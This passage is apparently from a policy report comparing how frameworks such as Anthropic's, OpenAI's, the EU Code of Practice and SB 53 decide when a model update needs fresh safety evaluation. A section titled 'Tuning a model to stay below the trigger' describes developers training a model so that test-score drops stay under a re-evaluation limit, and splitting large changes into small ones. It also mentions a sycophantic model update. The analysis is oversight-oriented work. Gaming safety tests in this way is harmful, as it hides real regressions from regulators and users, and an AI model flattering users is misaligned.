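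Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the delay let its teams improve the methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the changelog in its current policy, the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

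A related argument is that successive models are often alike. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models if the developer justifies grouping them. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested. Fully assessing every release would use experts' time on questions they had answered a few weeks earlier, and could delay updates that fix a known danger.

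These are good reasons not to repeat the full assessment for every update, but much weaker reasons to skip automated tests, which a provider can run each time without convening its experts. OpenAI itself argues that frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep pace, with occasional "deep dives", which include testing by human experts and laboratory studies, to check that the automated results are sound.

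This division of labour is sensible if the deep dives happen often enough to find what the automated tests miss. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. An automated test that finds no new danger should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of safety than a full assessment with the same result.

### Two proposals for clearer triggers

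Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each linked to a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on capability tests, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
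| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing per reply or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

This design has the advantage of applying the least demanding duty, disclosure, to the most updates. A provider would not have to argue about whether a new system prompt was important before disclosing it. The disclosure would also give outside monitors a start date for a new comparison.

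The component list omits model weights. On a literal reading, a provider could train a model further without disclosing anything, as long as the effects stayed below the limits for capability and drift. Adding weights to the list would close this gap with little downside. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations and do not specify which behaviours matter most.

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes sorting updates by type instead. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools could have a simplified assessment or none. Regulators would encourage updates that improve safety and would not put them through the same hurdles as major changes.

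The top tier could be very large. If it included the 61.1% of updates that the researchers counted as potentially increasing systemic risk, each of the five companies would have had to complete about 17 comprehensive assessments in 16 months, or roughly one a month. At 20 business days of testing per assessment, a company would be testing almost continuously. The tiers would need a narrower definition of new features or a way to assess several updates together.

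Classifying an update before testing it is also risky. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update to be subtle, so the company might have placed it in the lowest tier. Minor improvements can accumulate too. The Future Society's study found that, compared with their initial releases, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. A provider should therefore choose a tier based on the total gains since the last full assessment.

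### Tuning a model to stay below the trigger

A developer that knows which test triggers a costly re-evaluation has a reason to keep any drop in its score below the limit. Suppose a fall of two points on a fixed set of safety questions requires a full re-evaluation, and a new version scores three points lower. The developer could train it on similar questions until the drop was only 1.9 points, even if the model still behaved worse in real conversations. This could happen without cheating, since engineers routinely fix the problems they find in testing.

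Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge the problem and suggest two remedies. Regulators could regularly replace the test questions, or qualified outsiders could keep a set that the developer never sees. Neither would eliminate the problem, because a developer can still learn which subjects the tests cover.

A developer could also split one large change into several small ones. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one, as Anthropic did under version 2.2, prevents this. Component triggers are harder to avoid by tuning, because a provider either edited the system prompt or did not. But outsiders usually cannot see the edit and must trust the provider to report it.

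### Three updates under the main rules

Suppose a provider makes three separate updates to a widely used chatbot. It rewrites the system prompt to make answers shorter, lets the chatbot send email, and gives the model further post-training that makes it somewhat better at coding. The table shows the likely result for each update under each set of rules. Several entries depend on judgements the provider would make itself.

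| Rules | New system prompt | New tool access | Post-training refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Probably no full assessment | Full assessment before release if the change is material | Full assessment before release if the change is material |
| AI Act, if the chatbot is part of a high-risk system | New conformity assessment only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same test, but more likely to apply | Same test, with an exception for planned changes in systems that keep learning |
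| California's SB 53 | Probably nothing | Unclear, because the law refers to modified models | New transparency report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Probably nothing, unless it weakens a safeguard | Next Risk Report, or sooner if the model counts as significantly more capable | Next Risk Report, or sooner if the model is significantly more capable |
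| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Probably not covered | Covered if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Covered if capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Disclosure, plus more if behaviour shifts | Disclosure, plus re-evaluation if a dangerous capability appears | Documentation or re-evaluation, depending on the measured change |
| The Future Society | Simplified assessment or none | Comprehensive assessment | Comprehensive assessment if it expands capabilities |

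The system prompt receives the least attention under current rules, although the Grok incidents show how much harm a few lines can do. The Code of Practice includes hateful content among the risks that providers should consider, so a prompt that could lead to hateful replies might still require retesting, but only if the provider recognised the danger before release.

The new email tool is more likely to get a proper review, because several of the rules mention tools or new features. The coding refresh is the least predictable, because the provider must decide whether the improvement is "material", "substantial" or "significant", and may reach a different answer under each set of rules.

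Triggers that apply before release also do not cover accidental changes, such as the server faults that affected Claude in 2025, because nobody decides to release them. For these changes, the Code relies on monitoring and incident reports. A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen. Each deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors its live system poorly may report the harm long after it happened.
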